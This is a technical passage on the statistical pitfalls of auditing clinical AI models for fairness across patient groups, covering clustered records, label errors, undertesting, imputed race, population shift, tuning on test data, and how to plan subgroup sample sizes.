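Liang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model*, use the larger group only to estimate sampling noise and leave the small group's estimate unchanged. They tested two models that detect cardiovascular disease on chest CT scans, with 371 test scans from Black patients and more than 12,000 from White patients. They drew 10,000 random samples of 371 scans from the White patients and checked where the result for Black patients fell among the results for those samples. They assume that a fair model's results are equally uncertain in both groups at equal sample size.

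One model's accuracy averaged 84.6% in the White samples, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points, and was 77.6% for Black patients (p = 0.0001). The other model's accuracies were 85.1% and 82.5% (p = 0.076). The standard deviation matches √(p(1 − p)/n) for 371 independent scans, so the resampling mostly replaces the small group's p̂ with the majority's in the standard error. This is sensible for testing equality, and it avoids a zero standard error when the small group's rate happens to be 100%. It does not give an interval for the gap, because a group with a different true rate also has different noise. The calculation also treats repeated scans of the same patient as independent.

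Samples drawn from the White patients also reflect the White patients' disease rate. The counts that match the published precision and recall imply that about 32% of the Black patients' scans showed disease, compared with 20% of the White patients'. Both models recognised healthy scans much better than diseased ones, so accuracy drops in any group with more disease. If the second model had the same sensitivity and false positive rate for Black patients as for White patients, it would be only about 81% accurate for Black patients, slightly below its actual accuracy for them. The difference in prevalence therefore shows up as a disparity. If the disease rates were reversed, the same effect could hide a real disparity. Sampling the majority's diseased and healthy scans separately, in the small group's proportions, would remove this problem.

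Liang and colleagues also compared full ROC curves. The first model did significantly better on 2,414 of the 10,000 White samples than on the Black patients' scans, and significantly worse on 22. A binomial test against an expected rate of 20% gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴. But all 10,000 comparisons use the same 371 scans from Black patients, so they are far from independent. With 100 samples and the same proportion of significant results, the p-value would be around 0.2, even though the patients would be the same. When the researchers replaced the Black patients' scans with random sets of White patients' scans, some of those sets also produced unusually many significant comparisons, as would be expected from chance differences between small samples.

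## What the bounds leave out in clinical test sets

The bounds and intervals so far assume that patients are drawn independently from the population of interest, that the test set is untouched, and that the records give each patient's outcome and group correctly. Clinical test sets often violate several of these assumptions at once.

Some violations make an interval too narrow, and others shift its centre away from the true value. Adding patients narrows the interval without removing the shift, so the interval misses the true value more often. Suppose wrong diagnoses shift an estimated gap by 5 percentage points. If the standard error is 17 points, as in the running example, a 95% interval still contains the true gap in 94% of test sets. If the standard error is 2.5 points, the interval contains the true gap in only 48% of them.

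| Assumption | Common violation | Effect on the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent records | Several visits per patient, few hospitals | Too narrow |
| Correct outcomes | Wrong diagnoses, untested patients | Wrong centre |
| Known groups | Missing or imputed race | Wrong centre |
| Patients from the population of interest | Selective recruitment, a different hospital | Wrong centre |
| No choices based on the test data | Tuned threshold, picked subgroup, repeated testing | Too narrow and wrong centre |
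| One fixed model | Retraining, different numerical precision | Too narrow for claims about the training method, wrong centre for a changed model |

### Repeated patients and shared hospitals

A model that misses the disease on one scan of a patient will probably miss it on that patient's other scans. Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the correlation between two results from the same patient. The average of m results from one patient then has the variance

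p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose B's six sick patients have five scans each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 30 scans give as much information as 10 independent ones. The standard error of B's sensitivity is 12.6 points, while the formula for 30 independent scans gives 7.3. Even with unlimited scans of the same six patients, the effective sample size would stay below 12.

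Concentration bounds need a similar correction. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 25 points for 30 independent scans. If the 30 scans come from six patients with five scans each, the sample size in the bound has to be six, because replacing one patient replaces all five of that patient's scans. The half-width is then 55 points.

If some patients have more records than others, m in the design effect becomes Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of records from patient i. In the readmission data that *Same Model, Different People* audited, the 43 and 31 readmissions in the two racial groups came from only 38 and 24 patients. The standard error of the sensitivity gap between these groups is about 9 points, as given earlier, if readmissions are independent. If each patient's readmissions were perfectly correlated, it would rise to 11.0 points if no patient had more than two, and to 14.4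 points if one patient in each group accounted for all the repeats.

Ignoring clustering makes confidence intervals far less reliable when each patient contributes hundreds of records. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated 50 to 200 clusters with 100 to 300 records each. When all records in a cluster were strongly correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true sensitivity only about 20% of the time. With 50 clusters, the true standard error was 5.0 points, but the estimate that ignored clustering was 0.6. When the correlation was weaker between more distant records, coverage was about 75%.

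Their remedy is to add up the errors within each cluster before squaring them. If the model detects dᵢ of patient i's mᵢ sick records, the estimated variance of sensitivity is

Σ(dᵢ − p̂mᵢ)² / (Σmᵢ)²

This "sandwich" estimator needs no value for ρ, and it brought coverage to about 94% in the same simulations. A patient-level bootstrap has the same purpose. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of clinical decisions over time, samples patients with replacement and keeps all of each patient's cases.

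Both remedies need many clusters. Hong and colleagues found slight undercoverage with 50 clusters and recommend more caution with fewer. If there are six patients and the model always detects their disease, both methods give a standard error of zero.

Some datasets do not identify which records belong to the same patient. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson’s disease care* analysed 1,813 hospital episodes from one such dataset. For a range of cluster sizes, it reports the weakest within-patient correlation at which each result would lose statistical significance. An analyst can do the same for a fairness gap. A gap of 2.5 standard errors stops being significant at the 5% level once the design effect exceeds 1.63, which takes a correlation of 0.31 if each patient has three episodes.

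Hospitals form much larger clusters, so even a weak correlation matters. With 100 patients per hospital and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so 300 patients from three hospitals give an overall rate about as precisely as 100 independent patients would. The estimated gap between groups may be less affected. For example, a hospital's old scanner could lower sensitivity equally in both groups, and that effect cancels in the difference unless most of B's patients attend that hospital.

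Catalogues of intraclass correlations can help in choosing ρ, but they describe patients' characteristics rather than a model's errors. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, for example, covers 39 characteristics of adults with chronic conditions. Two patients at one clinic may have similar blood pressure without a model making similar errors on them.

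### Wrong diagnoses and untested patients

Test labels can be wrong. Let v be the share of patients labelled sick who really are sick. If label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, then

measured sensitivity = v × true sensitivity + (1 − v) × false positive rate

Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 12.5% in two groups, and 5% of labels are wrong among both sick and healthy patients. In a group where 20% of patients are sick, v, the share of patients labelled sick who really are, is 0.83, and the measured sensitivity is 68%. In a group where 10% are sick, mislabelled healthy patients make up more of the apparent cases, so v falls to 0.68 and the measured sensitivity to 58%. A larger test set would not remove this 10-point gap, because it comes from the label errors and the difference in prevalence.

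In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept models fixed and randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels. They measured calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On an income prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed this error by at least 20%. On all six tasks, the percentage change was larger in the smallest group than in the largest.

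Small group size explains at most part of that pattern, because the average shift in the formula above does not depend on the number of patients. A few flipped labels can substantially change a small group's result, which adds random variation, but the groups may also have differed in how common the outcome was or how well the model was initially calibrated.

The remedy is to have a second clinician check the labels, which takes little work for the 30 patients in B. If the clinician can't check everyone, they should review a random sample of the patients labelled sick and another of those labelled healthy. The analyst can then estimate v separately for each group and solve the formula for the true sensitivity. The formula no longer holds if the labels and the model's predictions contain similar errors, for example because both rely on the same scan.

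Many patients never have a definitive test. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) warns that datasets often record untested patients as healthy, so the labels are less accurate for groups that doctors test less often.

Undertesting a group can make a model look better for that group. Suppose half of the sick patients in each of groups A and B have obvious disease, which the model detects 95% of the time, and half have subtle disease, which it detects 65% of the time. The true sensitivity is 80% in both groups. Doctors test everyone with obvious disease, but they test 90% of those with subtle disease in A and only 40% in B. Among tested patients, the measured sensitivity is then 81% in A and 86% in B.

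The model also appears to raise more false alarms in B, because it correctly flags some sick patients whom the dataset labels healthy. If one in five patients in B is sick and the model flags 12.5% of the healthy ones, the measured false positive rate is about 16%.

Selective testing can even reverse conclusions about what a model has learned. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models for detecting acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Only an invasive test can confirm the disease, and some forms barely show on the ECG.

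Doctors also use symptoms and blood test results that the model does not see to decide whom to test. Among patients with a given ECG, let a be the probability of being tested for those who have a form of the disease that the ECG cannot show, and b the probability for those who do not. By Bayes' rule, the odds of having this form are multiplied by a/b among tested patients and by (1 − a)/(1 − b) among untested ones.

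For example, suppose 10% of all patients have invisible disease, and among those with normal ECGs, doctors test 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of the others. Then 50% of the tested patients with normal ECGs have the disease, compared with 1.2% of the untested ones. If doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, close to 10% of the tested patients in that group have it. A model trained on tested patients can therefore learn to associate a normal ECG with a higher risk of disease.

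Three models that Schubert and colleagues trained to predict stents or bypass surgery had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among patients who had the invasive test. For serious cardiac events within 30 days among untested patients, their AUCs were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. Some of the drop may reflect the change of outcome. But their explanation for the drop is supported by the fact that models trained on forms of the disease that show clearly on the ECG kept AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 in untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which may not show on the ECG, fell to 0.31.

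Testing only on patients with observed results can also understate a model's performance. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated models that flag unnecessary laboratory tests and found that the AUC among these patients was up to 20% below the models' actual performance.

Weighting each tested patient by one over the probability of being tested can correct the estimate if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions to test, which they do not in the ECG example. The most reliable remedy is to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would normally leave untested. If that is too risky or expensive, analysts can follow all patients for an outcome that does not require the test, as Schubert and colleagues did.

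### Missing and imputed race

Hospitals often do not know patients' race. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a New York medical center where race was missing from more than 60% of records. Leaving these patients out is safe only if the model works equally well for patients with and without a recorded race. If the model detects 5 of the 6 sick patients recorded as members of group B, and another 6 sick members have no recorded race, its sensitivity across all 12 could be anywhere from 42% to 92%.

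Analysts may instead estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, gives each person a probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic groups. An analyst can then count someone with a 0.3 probability of belonging to a group as three tenths of a member.

These estimates can understate a gap even if the total for each group is correct. Suppose 1,000 patients are sick, 100 of them in group B and 900 in group A. A model misses 40 in B and 160 in A, so its miss rates are 40% and 18%. The estimated probabilities add up to 30 members of B among the missed patients and 70 among the detected ones. The total of 100 is right, but B's miss rate appears to be 30% and A's 19%. The measured gap is 11 points, half the true gap of 22.

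Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive a formula for this error in large samples:

bias = [(1 − w)fε − w(1 − f)ε′] / s

Here w is the group's estimated miss rate, f is the miss rate across all groups, and s is the group's share of the sick patients. The average error in the group probabilities is ε among missed patients and ε′ among detected ones. In the example, ε is −10/200 = −0.05 and ε′ is 10/800 = 0.0125, so the formula gives a bias of −10 points for B.

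The true values of ε and ε′ are unknown without the patients' actual race, so Wastvedt and colleagues choose a plausible range for each. They correct the estimate across those ranges and use the bootstrap to account for sampling noise, which gives an interval that covers both sources of error. They applied the method to an algorithm that informs osteoporosis treatment.

The choice of ranges is the weak point. In the example, the average estimated probability among missed patients is 0.15, so without further information ε could lie between −0.85 and 0.15. Asking a random sample of patients to report their own race would narrow that range. The sample must include enough missed patients, because the errors may differ between missed and detected patients.

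### A different population

A test set can misrepresent the patient population even if every label is correct. In the earlier example with obvious and subtle disease, sensitivity is 80% when half the cases are obvious. If 80% of the cases in a test set are obvious, sensitivity will be 89%, however large the test set is.

In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) correct this kind of error with a second sample that represents the target population but has no outcome labels. They assume that the same subtypes of positive and negative cases occur in both samples and that only the proportions differ. Their algorithm estimates the proportions and reweights the labelled cases. An analyst can measure the gap in positive predictions directly in the second sample, without this correction.

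In the example, each obvious case would receive a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each subtle case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This moves the average estimate back to 80% but makes it noisier. The effective sample size falls by about a third, so six sick patients provide about as much information as four. Weighting cannot help if the labelled data contain no patients with the subtle form.

Moving a model to another hospital changes both the patients and the way staff record information. Jeanselme and colleagues took a model trained on Stanford's health records and tested it on patients at Columbia in New York. Patients averaged 28.6 distinct recorded events per year at Stanford and 118.4 at Columbia. The transferred model consistently performed worse than the same type of model trained locally. A fairness gap measured at the first hospital would be a poor guide to the gap at the second, so the second hospital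 needs its own test set.

Before those data are available, an analyst can use Ehyaei and colleagues' method to calculate the worst-case gap across all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the test data. This distance measures how far patients' features would have to move to turn one population into another. In the simplest version, each patient's features can move by at most δ.

Suppose that one of the five sick patients the model detected in B and one of the eleven it missed in A are each close enough to the decision boundary that a move of δ would change the model's prediction. In the worst case, both predictions change, so B's sensitivity falls by 16.7 points and A's rises by 1.9. B's measured lead of 3.7 points becomes a deficit of about 15 points.

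Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees a gap of at most ε:

|measured gap| + (share of all patients within δ of the boundary) / (share in the smaller group) ≤ ε

For sensitivity, the smaller group is the sick patients in B, who make up 2% of the population. If 1% of all patients are close to the boundary, the second term alone is 50 percentage points. The condition is this strict because it covers the case where all the patients near the boundary are in B.

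The certificate requires access to the model, because the auditor has to find each patient's distance from the boundary, which can take a separate numerical calculation for every patient. Someone also has to choose δ, and the test data do not show how far future patients will differ. The method assumes that outcomes and groups are recorded correctly. It also keeps the share of each group and outcome fixed, so it does not cover a new hospital with a different disease rate. Extending the certificate from the test sample to the underlying population requires a minimum sample size that depends on the family of models.

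### Choices made on the test data

A developer who adjusts the threshold on the test set can make the model look fairer than it is. If the developer lowers B's threshold until the model flags all six sick patients, the measured sensitivity in B will be 100%, although the true value may be 80%.

A bound can account for this choice even when the number of thresholds the developer tried is unknown. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, with a constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, gives the same half-width as Hoeffding's inequality but holds for every threshold at once. With 95% confidence overall, the measured sensitivity is therefore within 60 points of its true value in group B and within 20 points in group A at any thresholds, and the measured gap is within 81 points of the true gap. The bound does not remove the bias in the estimate at the chosen threshold.

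Picking a subgroup after seeing the results causes the same problem. *Same Model, Different People* includes a test that uses the same data to find the groups with the highest and lowest rates and to compare them. In the readmission data, one language model flagged 11 of 43 stays by readmitted Hispanic patients and 200 of 1,731 stays by readmitted White patients. The ordinary p-value for this difference is 0.005, which rises to 0.03 after a Bonferroni correction for the six possible pairs of groups. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a corrected p-value of 0.08. An auditor who names the pair in advance does not need the correction.

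Repeated testing is harder to correct for. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model that are equally fair and keeps the one with the best measured gap for B. If the errors were independent with a standard error of 17 points, the chosen version would look about 26 points better for B than it is. Tests on the same patients have correlated errors, which would reduce this bias to about 13 points if the correlation were 0.75.

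If the developer fixed all ten versions in advance, a union bound raises McDiarmid's half-width for the sensitivity gap from 58 to 74 points. If each version instead depends on the result of the previous test, the developer could have arrived at any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models after ten pass-or-fail results. A union bound over all of them gives a half-width of 99 points, which is almost uninformative.

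The best remedy is a final test set that nobody has used during development. Splitting an existing test set may leave only three sick patients from B in each half, so a developer with few patients should collect data from new patients for the final test.

### Retrained models and numerical settings

A bound for a fixed model says nothing about the next version, even if developers retrain it in the same way. If they do retrain it and test each version on new patients, then

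variance of the measured gap = average sampling variance + variance of the true gap between versions

Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 5 points between retrained versions of the model. If sampling noise is 17 points, the total is about 18 points, so retraining adds little. If a large test set reduces sampling noise to 2 points, the total is 5.4 points, and most of that variation comes from retraining and would not shrink with more test patients.

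An interval for a training method should include the variation between trained versions of a model, but an interval for one deployed model should not. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical image models, trained each model three times with different random seeds and, for some results, resampled both the images and the training runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

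Training a model repeatedly produces more results but adds no patients to the test set. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) tested models on 38 series of tumour measurements from 26 patients. Ten training runs would produce 380 results from the same 26 people, so the study uses repeated runs only to judge how stable training is and bases its intervals on patients.

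*Same Model, Different People* retrained a small neural network with a new random seed. This changed 3.4% to 8.0% of the network's decisions, depending on the dataset, and 6 of its 60 audit verdicts. Four of those six verdicts were about statistical significance and two were about whether groups were equivalent. Although some gaps moved by up to 5.9 points, no verdict on whether a gap was below the 5-point limit changed.

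The result can change even without retraining, because computers round numbers differently depending on their hardware and software. Many hospitals or vendors may also choose lower precision to save time and money. A decision changes only if the numerical error is larger than the distance between the patient's score and the threshold. In the audit, small changes in arithmetic altered some individual decisions but none of the main verdicts.

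Lower-precision configurations had larger effects. They account for the contrast mentioned earlier, in which 6 of 17 pass-fail verdicts changed when the sampling interval contained the 5-point limit and none of 43 changed when the interval excluded it. This comparison was made after the results were known, and the 17 gaps closest to the limit also included all six changes. An interval that excludes the limit is a useful sign that the verdict is stable, but it doesn't guarantee it. At a different threshold, one model's equalized odds gap fell from 7.4 to 4.6 points under lower precision, although its original interval ran from 6.5 to 8.1.

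Lower precision can also act like a change of threshold. In an employment audit, a larger language model selected 45% of people at standard precision and 54% at lower precision. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model failed at standard precision but passed at lower precision. When the lower-precision version selected the same number of people as the original, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again.

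Changing a model's hardware, software or numerical precision can change its decisions on the same patients. A wider sampling interval does not account for this, because it covers only variation from the choice of patients. The auditor should test the exact configuration that the clinic will use. If the clinic later changes that configuration, the auditor can run the new one on the same patients and compare the decisions one by one.

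## Planning subgroup sizes and reporting what stays unresolved

A team that plans its test set in advance can use the size of the gap that matters in the clinic to decide how many patients to recruit from each group. If it cannot recruit enough patients from a group, it still has to report something about that group, and researchers disagree about what to report.

### From a clinical gap to a number of patients

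Planning starts with the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as whether a hospital adopts the model. Clinicians and patients have to choose this gap, because no statistical formula determines it. If 1,000 members of a group develop the disease each year, lowering sensitivity by 10 percentage points means missing 100 more of them. The calculations below use a 10-point gap for the running example.

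The team then plans for either power or precision. Power is the probability that a test finds a gap of the chosen size statistically significant, and most studies aim for 80%. Precision is the width of the confidence interval. If the true gap is 10 points and the interval extends 10 points on either side of the estimate, power is only about 50%, because half of all test sets would show a gap smaller than 10 points and their intervals would include zero.

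For 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors. An estimate becomes significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the other 0.84 ensures that four in five estimates pass that line. Therefore

minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

where p is each group's true sensitivity and n its number of sick patients. With 54 sick patients in A, 6 in B and a sensitivity of 80% in A, the minimum detectable gap is 53 points. B's sensitivity would have to be as low as 27% before this test set would reliably reveal a problem.

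Suppose the true sensitivities are 80% in A and 70% in B, and the test set has nine sick patients from A for every one from B. The formula then requires 179 sick patients from B. One in five members of B is sick, so the team needs 895 members of B. Group B makes up 10% of all patients, so the whole test set needs 8,950 patients, about 30 times as many as the example has.

The final number is usually higher. A group of 895 contains 179 sick patients only on average, and the team needs about 975 members for a 90% chance of getting at least 179. If the team expects 10% of patients to lack a confirmed diagnosis or a recorded group, it should divide the total by 0.9. If it counts scans instead of patients, it has to multiply the required number by the design effect. With two scans per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the requirement rises from 179 to 269 scans, which come from about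 135 sick patients.

### Proportional sampling or deliberate recruitment

Most of the 8,950 patients are in A and add little to the precision of the estimated gap. The table compares this proportional sample with one that has equal numbers from both groups. The power calculations assume a sensitivity of 80% in A and a lower one in B, and the interval calculations assume 80% in both.

| Aim | Sick patients from B, proportional | All patients, proportional | Sick patients per group, equal | All patients, equal |
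|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power for a 20-point gap | 51 | 2,550 | 79 | 790 |
| 80% power for a 10-point gap | 179 | 8,950 | 291 | 2,910 |
| 80% power for a 5-point gap | 645 | 32,250 | 1,091 | 10,910 |
| 95% interval of ±10 points | 69 | 3,450 | 123 | 1,230 |
| 95% interval of ±5 points | 274 | 13,700 | 492 | 4,920 |

Recruiting equal numbers from A and B cuts the total by about two thirds, but detecting the 10-point gap then takes 1,455 members of B instead of 895. If members of B are hard to find, a compromise is to recruit two members of A for each member of B, which takes 3,420 patients, 1,140 of them from B. Detecting the 10-point gap requires at least 165 sick patients from B, however many patients come from A.

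If the team deliberately recruits extra members of B, it has to weight each group by its share of the sick patients in the population to estimate overall sensitivity. It should also recruit members of B in the same settings as members of A, because extra patients from a specialist clinic may have more obvious disease, which would raise B's measured sensitivity. Recruiting only sick patients is an efficient way to estimate sensitivity, but the sample can't be used to estimate positive predictive value, which depends on how common the disease is.

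### Precision-based sizes for validation studies

Medical statisticians usually choose a sample size that will give precise estimates when they validate a prediction model on new patients. Older rules of thumb set a minimum of 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that such rules don't account for the model or the setting. They instead set a target confidence interval width for each of several performance measures, calculate the sample size each one requires, and use the largest.

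Their example is a model that predicts which patients admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Estimating the c statistic (AUC) to the target precision takes 347 patients. Estimating the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate, takes 949. The validation study therefore needs 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. Meeting the same targets within a group that makes up 10% of patients would take about 9,500 patients in total if the group resembled the whole population.

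Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, add formulas for sensitivity, predictive values and other measures that depend on a threshold. For sensitivity,

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

where SE is the target width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. They suggest a width of at most 10 points. For B's sensitivity of 80%, that takes 246 sick patients, or 1,230 members of B.

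The formula relies on the normal approximation and can give far too small a sample size when sensitivity is close to 100%. At a low threshold, the COVID-19 model has a sensitivity of 98.8%, and the formula gives a sample size of only 42 patients, about 19 of whom would deteriorate. The model would detect all 19 in roughly 80% of such studies. Wilson's interval would then run from 83% to 100%, a width of 17 points instead of the intended 10. Whittle and colleagues report that the Agresti-Coull interval also leads to 42 patients, but their printed formula for that interval gives a width of about 25 points when all 19 are detected.

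All these calculations require a guess at the model's performance, which the study is meant to measure. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guess with a probability distribution based on earlier studies. The method repeatedly draws a possible true performance from this distribution, simulates a validation study of a given size and records the width of the interval. Researchers can then choose a size for which the average width meets the target, or one for which the width meets it with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the "assurance".

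For example, suppose a model detected 24 of 30 sick patients from B in an earlier study. If we start from a uniform prior, the model's true sensitivity for B could plausibly be below 70%, where estimates are noisier. For a 90% chance of an interval at most 10 percentage points wide, the new study needs about 330 sick patients from B instead of 246.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also propose planning by the value of information, which is the expected clinical benefit of learning more about the model before deciding whether to use it. In their case study, this required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. The method can be applied separately to minority groups, which matters because a mistake that harms only a small group barely changes the average benefit across all patients.

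Teams that use existing data can run the calculation in reverse, from the dataset's fixed size to the expected interval widths. Riley and colleagues recommend doing this before paying for the dataset. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) addresses, for subgroups, the separate problem of how many patients a team needs to develop a model.

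### Power in two simulations

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measured how often a real gap reaches significance. In its artificial data, the true sensitivity was 85% in a very large reference group and 70% in several small groups. The 15-point gap reached significance in about 9% of runs when the small group had 5 positive cases, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. These counts include only positive cases, so if one patient in five is sick, a group needs 600 members to have 120 positive cases.

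A significant result from a very small group also exaggerates the gap. With five positive cases, the test can show a significant deficit only if the model detects at most two of them. The measured sensitivity is then 40% or lower, so the measured gap is at least 45 points, three times the true gap.

Roy and colleagues give a planning table for a 5-point gap, but its two results columns contradict each other. With 8,000 people per group, the table lists a minimum detectable gap of 1.6 points at 80% power, yet only 73% power to detect the larger 5-point gap. The last column below gives the detectable gap recalculated to agree with the published power.

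| People per group | Published power for a 5-point gap | Published detectable gap, in points | Recalculated detectable gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9% | 6.5 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 4.6 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 26% | 3.2 | 11 |
| 4,000 | 45% | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 8,000 | 73% | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 12,000 | 88% | 1.3 | 4.4 |

The power column fits a calculation in which about 14% of each group is in the denominator and the rate is 30%, but the published detectable gaps fit one in which everyone is in the denominator and the rate is about 16%. A planner who relied on those gaps would recruit far too few patients to compare sensitivity. In the accompanying text, the sample size given for 80% power is roughly 8,000 people per group, but the assumptions that fit the power column require about 9,400.

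The error does not affect the minimum detectable gaps that Roy and colleagues calculate for each patient attribute, because those calculations correctly use the number of positive cases in the smallest group. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant in any of their 16 simulated diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 positive cases, so the minimum detectable gap was 33 points. They conclude that the lack of significance is not evidence that the model treats age groups equally.

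### Showing that a gap is small

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap, so a model is more likely to pass when there is too little data. Equivalence testing instead assumes that the gap is at least as large as a chosen margin, in one direction or the other. The analyst concludes that the groups are equivalent only after rejecting both possibilities.

In practice, the analyst calculates a 90% interval and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error. With a margin of 10 points, the same interval supports several different verdicts:

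| 90% interval for the gap, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −4 to +6 | Equivalent within the margin |
| +2 to +7 | A real gap, but smaller than the margin |
| +13 to +31 | A gap larger than the margin |
| +3 to +24 | A real gap of unresolved size |
| −31 to +20 | Unresolved |

The last interval is Newcombe's interval for the running example. The data are compatible with equal sensitivity, but also with a large gap in either direction.

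Proving equivalence takes many patients. If the true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, a model needs 153 sick patients from B to have an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin, which means 7,650 patients in total in a proportional sample. If B's sensitivity is really 75%, the 5-point gap is still within the margin and the model should pass, but the same chance of passing now requires 508 sick patients from B and 25,400 in total. The margin must be fixed before anyone sees the results, since almost any model would pass with a wide enough margin.

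*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group as unresolved when an auditor cannot certify a gap from the data, and reporting the group's size, the raw gap, the interval and a power analysis. The auditor can then collect more data or combine the group with similar ones. If harm seems likely but the group is too small to test, the paper recommends other evidence, such as which features the model uses, how group membership could affect the outcome, and how staff make decisions in practice. For a chest X-ray model, for example, an auditor could check whether one group's X-rays more often come from older machines. This evidence can reveal a cause of unequal performance but does not measure the gap.

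### The dispute over small groups

An audit that must end in "pass" or "fail" needs a rule for unresolved groups. Some audits exclude groups below a minimum size. This leaves those groups unchecked and gives a developer a reason not to recruit patients from them, because one more patient might bring a group into the audit.

Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018 to keep small groups but weight them by size. Their rule multiplies the difference between a group's performance and the overall performance by the group's share of the population, and requires the result to stay below a limit. The weighting makes the audit statistically feasible because it allows larger differences for smaller groups, whose estimates are noisiest.

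Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people fairness audits are meant to protect. A 30-point difference for a group that makes up 10% of the population counts the same as a 6-point difference for a group that makes up 50%. With a limit of 0.01, a model can never fail the audit because of its errors on a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if it is wrong about every member.

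They also argue that weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall, a difference of 0.70. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted difference is 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted difference becomes 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014), although the model is no worse. This objection applies only when the weight is the group's share of the sample. Weights from a census or hospital register would remove this disincentive, but weighting would still set a lower standard for small groups.

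Himmelreich and colleagues instead propose a minimum standard with two versions, which differ in the burden of proof. The lenient "optimist's" version presumes that the model meets the standard until the data show otherwise, while the cautious "pessimist's" version presumes that it does not. If the true and estimated sensitivity are both 80%, the optimist's figure for a group falls from 93% with 25 sick patients to 87% with 100. The pessimist's figure rises from 67% to 73%, so a developer benefits from collecting more data only under that version.

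In their experiments on 18 datasets, both figures tended to rise as the data grew, and they suggest that even the optimist's version may not discourage data collection in practice. But they retrained the models on each larger sample, so the figures may have risen because the models improved. They also measured accuracy partly on records from the training data. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about a developer with a finished model who is deciding whether to test it on more patients.

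The pessimist's rule also has drawbacks. A test needs about 100 sick patients from a group to have an 80% chance of showing that a model with 80% sensitivity exceeds a 70% minimum. Some groups will never have that many, and their members could lose access to a useful model because they are rare. Testing all 2,592 intersectional groups mentioned earlier would require about 260,000 sick patients, even without a correction for multiple testing. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that collecting more data on small minorities also raises privacy concerns. A minimum standard can also miss inequality between groups that meet it, since a model with 95% sensitivity for one group and 75% for another would pass.

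A sensible compromise is to require proof for a short list of groups chosen in advance and to report all others as unresolved. A hospital could still use the model for an unresolved group if it keeps checking the results and sets a date to review them. This preserves the incentive to collect data without withholding the model from everyone in a rare group.

### What studies report and what guidelines ask for

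Most published studies do not report enough information to apply any of these rules. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of commercially available AI products for radiology. Only 77 (14%) gave both the product's performance by sex, age or race and the number of patients in each group. Only 8 did so for race or ethnicity. The review found no clear improvement over time.

When a study reports only an overall figure, a reader can calculate the worst performance in a group that is compatible with it. The worst case is that every error falls in that group. If S is the overall performance and x is the group's share of the patients,

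lowest possible performance = 1 − (1 − S)/x

For sensitivity, x has to be the group's share of the sick patients, which may differ from its share of all patients. Walston and colleagues used women's 47% share of all patients to calculate the 66% minimum mentioned earlier, for a product with an overall sensitivity of 84%. If women made up 35% of the sick patients, the minimum would be 54%.

For small groups, the formula often gives zero or a negative number, which means the model could have missed every sick patient in the group. In the running example, the model missed 12 of 60 sick patients, so the overall sensitivity of 80% does not rule out that it missed all 6 in B. The formula also describes only the patients in the study, so the group's true sensitivity could be lower still.

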